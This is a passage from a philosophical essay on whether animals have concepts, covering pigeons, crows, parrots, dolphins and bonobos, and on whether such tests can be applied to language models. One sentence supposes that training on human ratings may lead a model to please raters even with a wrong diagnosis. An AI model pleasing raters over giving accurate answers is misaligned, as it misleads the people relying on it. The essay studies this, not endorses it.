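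This defense makes the constraint too easy to satisfy. Whenever an animal fails to combine two representations, one could say that they belong to different systems. A creature with 100 tiny systems, each able to produce only a few thoughts, would then satisfy the constraint as well as a person does.

Aguilera Dreyse gives good reasons to doubt that a bee with Carruthers's modules has a single concept of yellow or of a hive. But his color example is invented, and his argument is weaker against the example of flying out and flying home, where the bee seems to use the same representation of a location both times. If so, bees can reuse at least one kind of representation, though perhaps only for finding their way.

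### Thoughts that nothing present prompts

Camp thinks that full conceptual thought requires more than recombination. A creature that could combine its representations in every possible way, but only when prompted by something it perceived or a need such as hunger, would be what she calls a "passive reactor", one of those "at the mercy of their environments". People can also think without such prompts, as when they imagine snow in July or plan a dinner while riding a bus. Camp calls this stimulus-independence, and in her view a full concept is one that a thinker can recombine in this way. She allows that many animals have more basic conceptual abilities.

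She connects stimulus-independence with working out how to reach a goal. To do this, an animal often has to think of a situation that neither exists nor is attractive in itself, such as holding a stick, because it would lead to something the animal wants.

"Prompted by the present situation" can mean several things. Dark clouds, for example, can prompt the thought of a storm that hasn't started yet. In *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, Danón (2022) therefore splits Camp's distinction into four grades.

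| Danón's grade | When the animal can think that *a* is *F* | Proposed example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only when it perceives signs that *a* is *F* here and now | Shorebirds defending their nests |
| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also when it perceives signs that *a* was, will be or is *F* at some other time or place | Bees following a dance |
| Lean spontaneous | Without any such signs, but only if it has experienced *a* being *F* or represents this innately | Chimpanzees bringing tools to termite nests |
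| Robust spontaneous | Even if it has never experienced *a* being *F* | Crows bending wire into hooks |

Sordahl studied the shorebirds, American avocets and black-necked stilts. Birds with eggs reacted more aggressively to gulls, which eat eggs, than birds with chicks did. Birds with chicks reacted more aggressively to herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their eggs or chicks didn't react to predators at all. Danón thinks this fits with the birds representing kinds of predators and attributing different dangers to them. It also fits with four separate responses, one for each pairing of gull or heron with eggs or chicks. To tell these explanations apart, as with Camp's dog, one would need to know whether a bird that learned something new about a gull while guarding eggs still used it while guarding chicks.

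The evidence for the third grade is better. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in central Africa, arrive at termite nests already carrying the tools they need, a stout stick to make a hole in the ground and a thinner one to fish out the termites. They must have picked up the sticks before they could see the nest, which suggests they had the nest or the task in mind.

Danón also describes an experiment in which great apes watched Martin-Ordas and colleagues hide frozen juice and a grape in two of three places. Apes prefer the juice, but it melts within an hour. After five minutes the apes went for the juice, and after an hour they went for the grape. They couldn't see which place held what, or whether the juice had melted, so they must have relied on memory. But the hiding places were in front of them and may have prompted the memory. The chimpanzees with the sticks had no such reminder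 in view, although something else, such as hunger or a familiar path, might have prompted them.

For the fourth grade, Danón relies mainly on a New Caledonian crow called Betty. Weir and colleagues gave two crows a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one for lifting a small bucket of food out of a pipe. On the fifth trial, the other crow took the hook away. Betty failed several times with the straight wire, then bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did the same on most later trials. She had not been trained with flexible materials or shown how to bend wire, so Danón concludes that she thought of the wire as having a shape she had never known wire to have.

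Christian Rutz and colleagues weakened this conclusion in 2016, when they reported that New Caledonian crows often bend plant stems when making tools, so Betty may have been applying a habit of her species to a new material. Rooks are a better case because they don't use tools in the wild. Bird and Emery gave four rooks a straight wire and the same kind of bucket, and all four made hooks and got the food. In another experiment, three of 13 Goffin's cockatoos succeeded, but none did so on the first trial, and only one succeeded without the help of preparatory steps. A bird that succeeds only after several trials may have bent the wire by accident and noticed that it worked. The rooks probably come closest to the fourth grade, but four birds making one kind of tool show only that they can combine a few representations in a new way, not that they can do so freely.

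#### Does having a concept require stimulus-independence?

Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, argues that having a concept is different from having the abilities it helps explain. He thinks concepts are symbols stored in the mind, and that a creature's abilities depend on what the rest of its mind can do with them. On this view, people can draw inferences about dogs partly because they have a symbol for dogs. Having the symbol couldn't explain that ability if the two were the same thing.

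Quilty-Dunn imagines a thinker with very little working memory, the kind of memory that holds information in mind while one uses it. Whenever this thinker tries to use its concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth, it runs out of memory before the thought is complete. Quilty-Dunn says that the thinker still has the concept and lacks only the memory to use it.

An animal could likewise have a concept that it uses to recognize things but can't keep active once they are out of sight. Suppose a chip in its brain gave it more memory, and it could then combine the concept freely with others. The chip would have added only memory, so the animal must have had the concept all along. Quilty-Dunn goes further and says a creature could have a concept it can never retrieve.

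The chip example is persuasive if the animal already has a separate symbol for the things it recognizes. If it has only an undivided response to them, more memory won't give it anything to recombine. So Quilty-Dunn needs evidence about how an animal's representations are built, and he looks for it in how people visually track objects. People can forget an object's color but remember which way it was pointing, or the reverse. If they stored the object as a picture, the same marks would show both color and direction, and we would expect them to forget both together. He concludes that these representations have separate parts for an object and its properties, much as the sentence "that is red" does.

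Given his argument, anyone who defines a concept as a representation that a thinker *can* reuse in different thoughts needs to specify what "can" means. If it means that the thinker could do so with a better memory, then stimulus-independence isn't required. Quilty-Dunn is probably right about this, since a person who becomes too confused to plan a dinner doesn't lose the concept DINNER. But a concept that an animal could never use wouldn't affect its behavior, so researchers would have no behavioral evidence for it. Stimulus-independence is therefore useful mainly as evidence. An animal that thinks of something that nothing present suggests must have a representation that it can use apart from perception, but an animal that fails to do so may only have a poor memory.

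### Approximate numbers

Some mental states may fail to recombine even in creatures that can combine others freely. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that such states aren't conceptual. His main example is the sense of approximate number, which people share with pigeons and many other animals. It lets them judge which of two groups is larger without counting. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than the difference, so telling 10 dots from 20 is easier than telling 110 from 120.

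Suppose a pigeon can compare two numbers only when the smaller is no more than 80 percent of the larger. It can tell that 38 is less than 50 (38/50 is 0.76) and that 39 is less than 50 (39/50 is 0.78). The pigeon therefore seems to have representations of 38, of 39 and of one number being less than another. According to the generality constraint, it should be able to combine these and think that 38 is less than 39. But 38/39 is about 0.97, so it can't tell them apart.

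Human infants show a similar pattern. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, describes an experiment by Xu and Spelke in which six-month-olds looked at displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. They looked longer again when the display changed to 4 or 16 dots, but not when it changed to 12. Infants used to 16 dots noticed a change to 8 or 32, but not to 12 or 24. They seemed to notice a change only when one number was at least twice the other. So an infant who could represent 12 as less than 24, and 8 as less than 16, apparently couldn't represent 12 as less than 16.

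Clarke replies that this misunderstands how the number sense works. Beck's argument assumes a cutoff beyond which an animal can't compare two numbers at all. According to the standard theory, comparisons only become less reliable as the numbers get closer. Each number produces an internal estimate that varies from one occasion to the next, and varies more for larger numbers.

Suppose the estimates vary around the true number with a standard deviation of 20 percent of that number. The pigeon will then correctly judge that *m* is less than *n* with probability Φ((*n* − *m*) / (0.2 × √(*m*² + *n*²))), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its average. For 40 and 50, this is Φ(10/12.8), or Φ(0.78), so the pigeon will be right 78 percent of the time.

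| Numbers compared | Smaller divided by larger | Predicted correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 and 50 | 0.76 | 83 percent |
| 39 and 50 | 0.78 | 81 percent |
| 40 and 50 | 0.80 | 78 percent |
| 38 and 39 | 0.97 | 54 percent |

At the usual level of statistical significance, an experimenter would need about 1,500 trials to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a pigeon that is right 54 percent of the time from one that is guessing. In a short experiment, the pigeon would therefore seem unable to compare the two numbers even if it could.

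Sanford and Halberda tested people with enough trials to detect such small effects. Clarke reports that adults did better than chance even with numbers in the ratio 50 to 51, the hardest ratio tested. The theory without a cutoff fitted the answers of 398 of the 410 participants, and fitted them better than a theory on which people give up and guess when a comparison gets too hard. Clarke concludes that the number sense does recombine its representations, and that noise only makes some of the results unreliable.

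His reply answers Beck's example well, though these results come from people rather than pigeons. The pigeon may also never have had separate representations of 38 and 39. If its estimates of the two overlap almost completely, it may represent both as "roughly 40". It would then have no separate parts to recombine, so its failure to compare them would not violate the constraint.

Even if Beck is right, he has shown only that some of an animal's states don't recombine and so aren't conceptual. Its other states could still be conceptual. Human adults have the same number sense, and they can also think that 38 is less than 39 by using the numbers they learned to count with.

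Small numbers don't always follow this pattern. Quilty-Dunn cites evidence that guppies can tell a group of three from a group of four, but not six from eight, although the ratio is the same. Jumping spiders notice the difference between one and two prey and between two and three, but not between three and six, which should be easier than two and three if only the ratio mattered. People also judge up to three or four things exactly, apparently using the same representations they use to track individual objects. Quilty-Dunn takes the similarity as evidence that these animals have such representations too, with separate parts for an object and its properties. The results suggest that the animals track individual things, but they are weaker evidence for the separate parts, because a guppy could track three fish without representing anything else about them.

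### A parrot that answered questions

Animals that have learned some symbols let researchers test recombination more directly. The best known is Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg taught to use English words. She showed him an object, such as a green wooden triangle, and asked him its color, shape or material. Pepperberg reported that he scored around 80 percent on such tests. A parrot that paid attention only to the object would give the same answer to all three questions and be right at most a third of the time.

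Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, based a theory of concepts partly on these results. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* sets out their two requirements. To have the concept RED, a creature must be able to focus on an object's redness rather than, say, its squareness, and something other than the redness itself must prompt that focus. The creature must also represent red as a color. Newen and Bartels think Alex met both requirements, since the question determined which property he named even though he saw the same object each time.

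Their first requirement is much weaker than Camp's stimulus-independence. Alex only had to respond to a green thing in a way that its greenness alone didn't determine, not think about green things when none were present. This is still more than Herrnstein's pigeons did when they pecked at pictures of trees, because they had only one way of responding to a tree.

Whether Alex met the second requirement is less clear. The word "color" might have drawn his attention to one aspect of the object, and he might then have said the word he had learned for what he saw. He could have answered this way without representing green *as a color*. But he also passed same-different tasks in which he had to say what two objects had in common, and could answer "color". There he used the word to report something about the objects, not just as a cue, which is better evidence that he grouped green with red and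 blue.

A parrot's answers to questions about an object's color and shape are good evidence of recombination if the object is new to the parrot. Suppose a parrot knows words for seven colors and five shapes. There are 35 combinations and two questions about each, so a parrot that had to memorize every answer would need to learn 70 of them. A parrot that could separate color from shape would need to learn only 12 words and what the two questions meant.

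Brandom also compares talking parrots to thermostats, because he thinks they don't grasp what follows from what they say. In *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot*, Nelson (2020) objects to dismissing them as mimics. Brandom's comparison seems unfair to Alex, who changed his answer when he was asked a different question about the same object, which a mimic would have no reason to do. But questions about color and shape test only whether Alex can identify these properties, not whether he knows what follows from an object's being green.

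### New commands for dolphins

Louis Herman and his colleagues tested whether two bottlenose dolphins, Akeakamai and Phoenix, could understand new combinations of familiar signs. Akeakamai learned a language of gestures in which the destination came first. The signs for *hoop*, *pipe* and *fetch*, in that order, meant that she should take the pipe to the hoop. If the trainer swapped the signs for *hoop* and *pipe*, she had to take the hoop to the pipe. Both dolphins carried out many commands they had never received before.

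With six objects that a dolphin could either carry or use as a destination, there are 30 such commands (6 × 5), and a dolphin could learn them all from seven signs. A dolphin that had memorized whole commands would fail on new ones. If it ignored the order of the signs, it would confuse each command with its reverse, and choosing between the two at random would make it right about half the time. A dolphin that obeys new commands and their reverses must be using the same sign for *hoop* in two different roles, the kind of reuse Evans had in mind. This is also close to what Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called systematicity. For example, someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

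However, the trainer put the commands together. Akeakamai had to understand each combination but not produce it, so her success shows at most the second of Danón's grades. She may also have combined the signs into a plan of action rather than a thought about how things are. She could treat the first sign as where to finish and the second as what to pick up, without thinking anything about hoops and pipes that could be true or false. Researchers could test this by asking her questions, such as whether the pipe was already at the hoop, instead of giving her orders.

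The training also makes the results from both the dolphins and Alex harder to interpret. If an animal learns separate signs for objects, actions and colors, it may start to think about them separately because it has the signs. Contrary to what Premack thought, matching relations turned out not to depend on such training, but other abilities might. So a trained animal's success shows that its species can *acquire* thoughts with reusable parts, not that untrained members of the species have them. Failure doesn't show much either, since the animal may not have understood the signs.

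### Calls in combination

Researchers can avoid the effects of training by studying calls that wild animals already use. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, asked whether bonobos combine calls into larger units whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts.

Meanings can combine in two ways. Berthet (2025) illustrates the difference with two English phrases in the lecture announcement *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*. A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, so the two meanings simply add together. A bad dancer isn't necessarily a bad person who dances, because "bad" changes what "dancer" contributes. Linguists call the first kind of combination trivial and the second nontrivial. Earlier studies had suggested that animals have only trivial combinations.

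The researchers worked from about 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the situations in which bonobos called, such as what the caller was doing. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so linguists can make a map that places such words close together. The researchers used this method to map bonobo calls and pairs of calls.

According to The New York Times (2025), four pairs landed far from both of the calls they contained. The researchers classified three of them as nontrivial. In one pair, a bonobo gives a high hoot, which it usually makes to get the attention of others far away, and then a low hoot, which it makes when it is excited. Together, the hoots may be a call for help from a bonobo under attack. Berthet told the newspaper that it would be like saying, "Pay attention to me because I am in distress."

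The map shows when bonobos use a pair of calls, but not what goes on in the caller's mind. A bonobo under attack far from its friends has a reason to call to them and is also very excited. Each of these states might produce its own hoot. The pair would then occur in a particular kind of situation, and so have its own place on the map, even if the caller hadn't combined two meanings. Researchers could play recordings to other bonobos and test whether their responses to the separate hoots predict their response to the pair. This would test what listeners understand, but it wouldn't show how the caller produced the pair.

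Four pairs are also a small sample for judging whether bonobos *re*combine calls. If no two pairs shared a call, there would be eight calls and no reuse. To apply Evans's constraint, researchers would want to find the same high hoot in several combinations, making the same contribution to each, as "bad" adds much the same meaning to "bad dancer" and "bad cook".

One also can't conclude much about an animal's thoughts from the calls it doesn't combine. Animals may have little reason to tell others about something they can think about. A chimpanzee that carries two different sticks to a termite nest has apparently connected the sticks, the nest and the order of the steps, whether or not it can tell another chimpanzee about them.

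## Whether tests made for animals can be given to language models

Experimenters can easily turn most animal tests into questions for a language model, but the answers are hard to interpret. An animal's success is evidence of a concept only if the experimenter can rule out other likely ways it could have succeeded without the concept. Those ways are different for a model, because it learned from text that people wrote.

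### The assumption behind each test

In the tree experiment, at least three of the four pigeons treated a picture of celery as a non-tree without having been told what celery was. A language model has probably trained on thousands of sentences that call celery a vegetable. If it says that celery isn't a tree, it may only be repeating those sentences, and then its answer is evidence that the people who wrote them had the concept TREE. Copying doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since people also copy classifications, and few have checked for themselves that whales are mammals. But it does make the answer weak evidence that the model has the concept. It would be better to ask about something nobody has classified. For example, an experimenter could invent a plant with a woody trunk and a crown ten meters up, describe it without using the word "tree", and ask whether someone could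 saw planks from it.

For a transfer test, the experimenter has to know what the animal has already seen. Cook and colleagues knew every picture their pigeons might have memorized, because they had shown the pigeons all of them. Companies rarely publish the text they train language models on, and nobody could read it all. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call newly written questions the best safeguard, but point out that it isn't clear how new a question has to be. One of their examples is the false-belief test. In a typical version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. If an experimenter changes the names, the new question may not appear in the training text, but a model could still answer it by following the pattern of older versions.

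Pigeons also do better on new photographs that resemble ones they have already seen, but in pigeon experiments the experimenter can compare the two sets. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for a language model if they train it themselves on data they have chosen. They can usually afford to do this only with small models, which may not behave like large ones.

Allen's criterion requires an animal to get better at telling things apart as a result of detecting its own mistakes. The improvement can last because learning changes the animal's brain, but a language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during use. A model that mistakes a description of a rope for one of a snake and then corrects itself may do better later in the same conversation, but it could make the same mistake in a new one.

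Forgetting a correction after the conversation ends doesn't by itself seem to disqualify a language model from having concepts. People with severe amnesia can correct themselves and then forget that they did, and nobody concludes that they have no concepts. But *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trained system from the same system with resources that it uses while running, such as the internet or a person's instructions. In this case, the model together with the conversation has improved. The correction must also be the model's own. If the model changes its answer after a user writes "Are you sure?", it may be reacting to the user, as a young vervet may react to adults that ignore its alarm call.

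The dolphins' responses to new combinations of signs were good evidence because they knew few signs and their trainers knew which commands they had already received. A language model often writes new sentences, and it is trained to put words together in plausible ways. It could write both "the hoop is in the pipe" and "the pipe is in the hoop" just by keeping track of which words can go where. The evidence would be better if the model also got the consequences right, for example that carrying off the pipe takes the hoop along when the hoop is in the pipe, but not necessarily when the pipe is in the hoop.

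Camp's criterion of stimulus-independence is harder to apply, because a language model writes only in response to a prompt. But a prompt that asks for a surprising story doesn't determine that the model will write about snow in July, just as a bus ride doesn't determine what a passenger plans for dinner.

### Why a model might fail

Researchers have often mistaken a flaw in a test for a limitation of the animal. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe a test in which someone puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models' difficulty with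 arithmetic on large numbers. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, which may split a long number in awkward places. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

The way an experimenter tests a model can also affect the result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to ask the model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, apparently because the first also requires an ability to make explicit judgments about grammar. Similarly, a model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out the steps.

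Anyone who blames a model's failure on something other than the ability being tested needs separate evidence, or any failure could be excused. Webb and colleagues found that models did as well as the average person, or better, on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. One can check this reply by giving the models a tool that counts for them. If they still failed, poor reasoning would probably be the cause.

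### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can find out whether a student understands haikus without asking about every poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

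Let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible examples and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, and *F*ₗ the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of items from *X* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\* itself, so a person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept.

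Suppose that people interpret "haiku" in only three ways, and that there are only four poems to ask about:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about snow | 5-8-5, about snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (*f*\*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary model that gets snow backwards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

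The 5-8-5 poem about a frog is a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The 5-7-5 poem about a frog isn't one, because someone who accepts any three-line poem also accepts it. The imaginary model answers the keystone correctly and then misjudges both poems about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the fake villages of the same name.

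A question about snow would reveal this model's error, but not the error of a model that goes wrong about trains. If a model could get any combination of poems wrong, four poems would allow 2⁴, or 16, interpretations. One right answer would leave eight of them, and an experimenter would have to ask about all four poems to be certain. With 20 poems, ten right answers would still leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, interpretations, and only one of them would be correct.

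Real models are not this erratic, because networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly. The argument therefore depends on what mistakes models make. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone is a valid test for models if *F*ₗ is the same as *F*ₕ, but a weaker condition is enough. The test is valid as long as every wrong interpretation in *F*ₗ gives a wrong answer to at least one keystone question, even if some of those interpretations involve mistakes that no person makes. In their experiments, models frequently misused concepts that they had defined correctly, so the keystone questions often failed to detect the mistakes.

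Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on other questions of the same kind. A person's score is also evidence of how well they would do on quite different tasks, such as writing a haiku or repairing a bad one, but using a model's score this way requires a further assumption.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people who can define a concept understand it, since students can memorize definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions as their main test of understanding, though they acknowledge that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. They also didn't measure how often people who define a concept correctly then misuse it, so it isn't clear how much people and models differ in this respect.

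Their standard for understanding a concept is also much higher than the standard for having one. Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles interprets "arthritis" incorrectly but can still think about arthritis. A potemkin is therefore evidence that a model misunderstands a concept in a way that people don't, but not that the model lacks the concept.

Animals, too, can give right answers for unexpected reasons, as the pigeons did when they sorted faces mostly by texture. A handful of carefully chosen pictures, such as the celery, can rule out only the mistakes that the experimenter thought of. But animals can't pass by reciting a definition, and experimenters usually test them with many new pictures. Pigeons and people also seem to find roughly the same pictures hard. The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) says that current models succeed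 and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If that is right, a short test designed for people is riskier to use on a model than on a chimpanzee.

### Whether a system that only handles text can represent trees

A model might use the word "tree" perfectly without representing trees. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could not represent concrete things at all. In his view, a representation has a function, and the parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. He concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself, because its function was to continue texts in likely ways, and for that it needed information about which words appear and which tend to follow.

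GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as who was king of England before John. Butlin argued that to do this it didn't need to represent the fact that John succeeded Richard I, only the fact that sentences to that effect are common. People could use GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world, but Butlin thought this was no reason to say it represented facts about the world, because those uses had not shaped the system.

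He reached a different verdict on chatbots designed for a task outside language. A medical chatbot, for example, might be designed to diagnose a patient and recommend what to do. It could do this reliably only by keeping track of the patient's actual symptoms, so it would probably represent rashes and swellings. It would also need to recombine these representations, because a swollen ankle and a swollen abdomen mean different things.

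Butlin thought that a chatbot that had never seen a rash could still share our concept RASH. People have concepts of many things that they know only from what others say, partly because they are prepared to let experts correct them, and a chatbot could be disposed to accept correction too. He did not claim that any existing chatbot had concepts.

Most current models fall between Butlin's two cases, because companies train them further after they have learned to predict text. If this training rewards programs that run correctly, a model must do more than produce likely text to succeed. If it rewards answers that human raters like, the model's task may be to please the raters, who can like a wrong diagnosis. The pigeon's training similarly left it unclear whether the bird's internal state stood for trees in pictures or only for some visual pattern.

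Butlin also moves too quickly from GPT-3's task to what it can represent. A system might represent the world *in order to* predict text, much as a grasp of physics would help someone guess the next word in a physics textbook. Butlin could answer that the statistics of physics sentences would work just as well, but experiments are needed to find out which of the two a network uses.

Many models now accept images as well as text. The appearance of a rash in a photograph depends on the rash, not on how somebody described it, so a model that examines the photograph can be wrong about something outside its text. Experimenters can also give such a model much the same test they gave pigeons, using slides of trees and other things. But its training may include pictures that people have labeled, so a right answer may still copy a human classification. Butlin's argument would still apply to a model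 whose only task was to write likely captions.

Chen and colleagues point out that systems which use external tools have more direct contact with the world. If a model predicts that a program will print 12 and then runs it, the program may print 13. The model then has evidence of a mistake that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which a test of error detection needs. A search tool helps less because it mostly returns more text by people.

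### Evidence that models represent things

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. Their best example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without a board or any rules, and learned to continue them with legal moves.

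Li and colleagues then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. Using only these, the probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But the probe might have been reconstructing the board from a stored list of moves, without the network itself representing the board. The researchers therefore changed the activations to fit a different board, without changing the list of moves. The network's next moves changed to fit the altered board, even when they were illegal on the real one.

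This experiment has the same logic as daubing a live ant with oleic acid. In normal play the moves and the board always agree, so the researchers separated them to see which one the network's behavior followed, and the behavior followed the board. The altered state could also be wrong about the game, and a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. The network also passed a transfer test. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network did equally well on those games.

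Goldstein and Levinstein discuss five conditions in all:

| Condition on a representation | Some of the evidence from models |
| --- | --- |
| It carries information about the thing | The probe could read the Othello board from the network's activations |
| It affects behavior | Changing those activations changed the network's moves |
| It supports ordinary reasoning | GPT-4's judgments of whether an improvised object was a mop depended on its purpose, structure and use, much as people's did |
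| Its structure mirrors the thing's structure | GPT-3 saw number codes for shades of red and then correctly matched codes to shades of blue |
| It arose through selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

The results for color came from Patel and Pavlick. To prevent GPT-3 from using color codes it might have memorized from its training text, they rotated the whole space of colors, so that each name went with a new code but the relations among the colors stayed the same.

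The evidence is strong for the Othello network and weaker for models in general, because the table combines results from several systems. Nobody has shown, for example, that the Othello network can reason about mops. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar that allows some moves and not others. No list of sentences fully determines what a tree is like in the way that a list of moves determines the board. They also accept that structure alone doesn't settle what a representation is about, since other things could be related to one another in the same way as colors.

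They conclude that models represent the world, but that the evidence on whether they have minds is inconclusive. They think that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. Having a concept doesn't require goals, but the Othello experiment doesn't show that the network could reuse its representation of the board in different thoughts.

### "It only predicts the next word"

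Critics often say that a model can't have concepts because it only predicts the next word, or only multiplies large tables of numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this objection etiological, because it appeals to how the model came about or how it produces its answers. They reply that the objection works only if the explanation it offers competes with an explanation in terms of thought, and is better. Neurons explain a person's behavior too, but we don't usually conclude that the person's beliefs play no part in it. Predicting the next word can also require reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system could remember the ending or work it out.

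They add that "it predicts the next word" is a poor explanation because it fits anything a model might write. It would be equally true of a model that got every question about trees right and one that got them all wrong, so it gives us no reason to expect one result over the other.

This is a good reply to the general objection, but it doesn't justify every test. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training may fully explain why it writes about having conscious experiences, since people describe such experiences in the training text. The training text also contains correct definitions, so a model that defines a concept correctly might just be repeating a definition it has stored. This explanation is much more specific than "it predicts the next word". If it is right, the model should do worse when it has to apply the concept to a case nobody has written about. An experimenter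 can test this without deciding whether predicting words is compatible with thinking.

A different objection is that small changes to a task make models fail. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake that people make. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't tell Moses from Noah.

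The comparison shows that one strange failure isn't enough to deny that a model has a concept. But if failures are common and appear wherever the wording is unfamiliar, repeating learned patterns would explain the model's successes better than having the concept would.

Grzankowski and colleagues end by defending what they call modest inflationism, the view that we may credit models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense but should be much more careful about consciousness. Part of their case is that people readily talk about models in these terms. This seems to be weak evidence, because models learn to write like people, so people would probably talk about them this way whether or not the models had beliefs. In the early 1900s, people also readily credited a horse, Clever Hans, with arithmetic, until it turned out that his owner was unintentionally cueing him.

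### Standards that people don't meet

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner argues that researchers often compare animals with an exaggerated picture of human performance, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. His main example is the debate about whether chimpanzees understand other minds. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, a skeptic, holds that such understanding requires an ability to reason abstractly about mental states in many kinds of situation. Yet he has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another.

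Some arguments about concepts set a standard that many people would also struggle to meet. Davidson's argument about the dog, for example, requires endless beliefs about trees.

Experimenters have sometimes tested models unfairly too. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

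Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success just because its method differs from ours. A network that uses an unfamiliar but general procedure for adding numbers can add, unlike one that looks up stored sums. This seems right for adding, where all that matters is getting the answer. The method matters more with a concept like TREE, because one method might involve representing trees and another might involve representing only sentences about them.

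Buckner questions how high the standard should be, not whether there should be one. A fair test would compare a model's results with those of ordinary people on the same test under the same conditions. If people also failed, the model's failure would be little evidence that it lacks the concept. It would not be a double standard to count the failure against the model if nearly all of them passed.

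### Whether evidence from inside can replace behavior

Researchers can record and change every activation in a model whose weights they have. Nobody can do this with a pigeon's brain, but cruder methods have been informative. Drake University's *relational learning* describes an experiment on transitive inference by Kandray, Acerbo and Lazareva. In this kind of task, an animal typically learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D, a pair it has never seen. It could succeed by working out the order, or by relying on how much reward each item has brought in the past. Some pigeons relied on past rewards and others didn't, and damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, impaired only those that didn't.

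Chen and colleagues use two imaginary systems to ask whether such differences matter. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and gets only 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks that understanding *is* good performance should say that LOOK-UP understands falling better, while someone who treats performance as evidence of what is going on inside a system will probably prefer EQUATION.

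A new question could tell LOOK-UP and EQUATION apart. If LOOK-UP has entries for one, two and four seconds, it has no answer for three, while EQUATION gives 44.1 meters (½ × 9.8 × 3²). But an experimenter who sees only the answers can't rule out that LOOK-UP has a longer list. Looking inside would settle that and give a reason to expect EQUATION to handle untested times.

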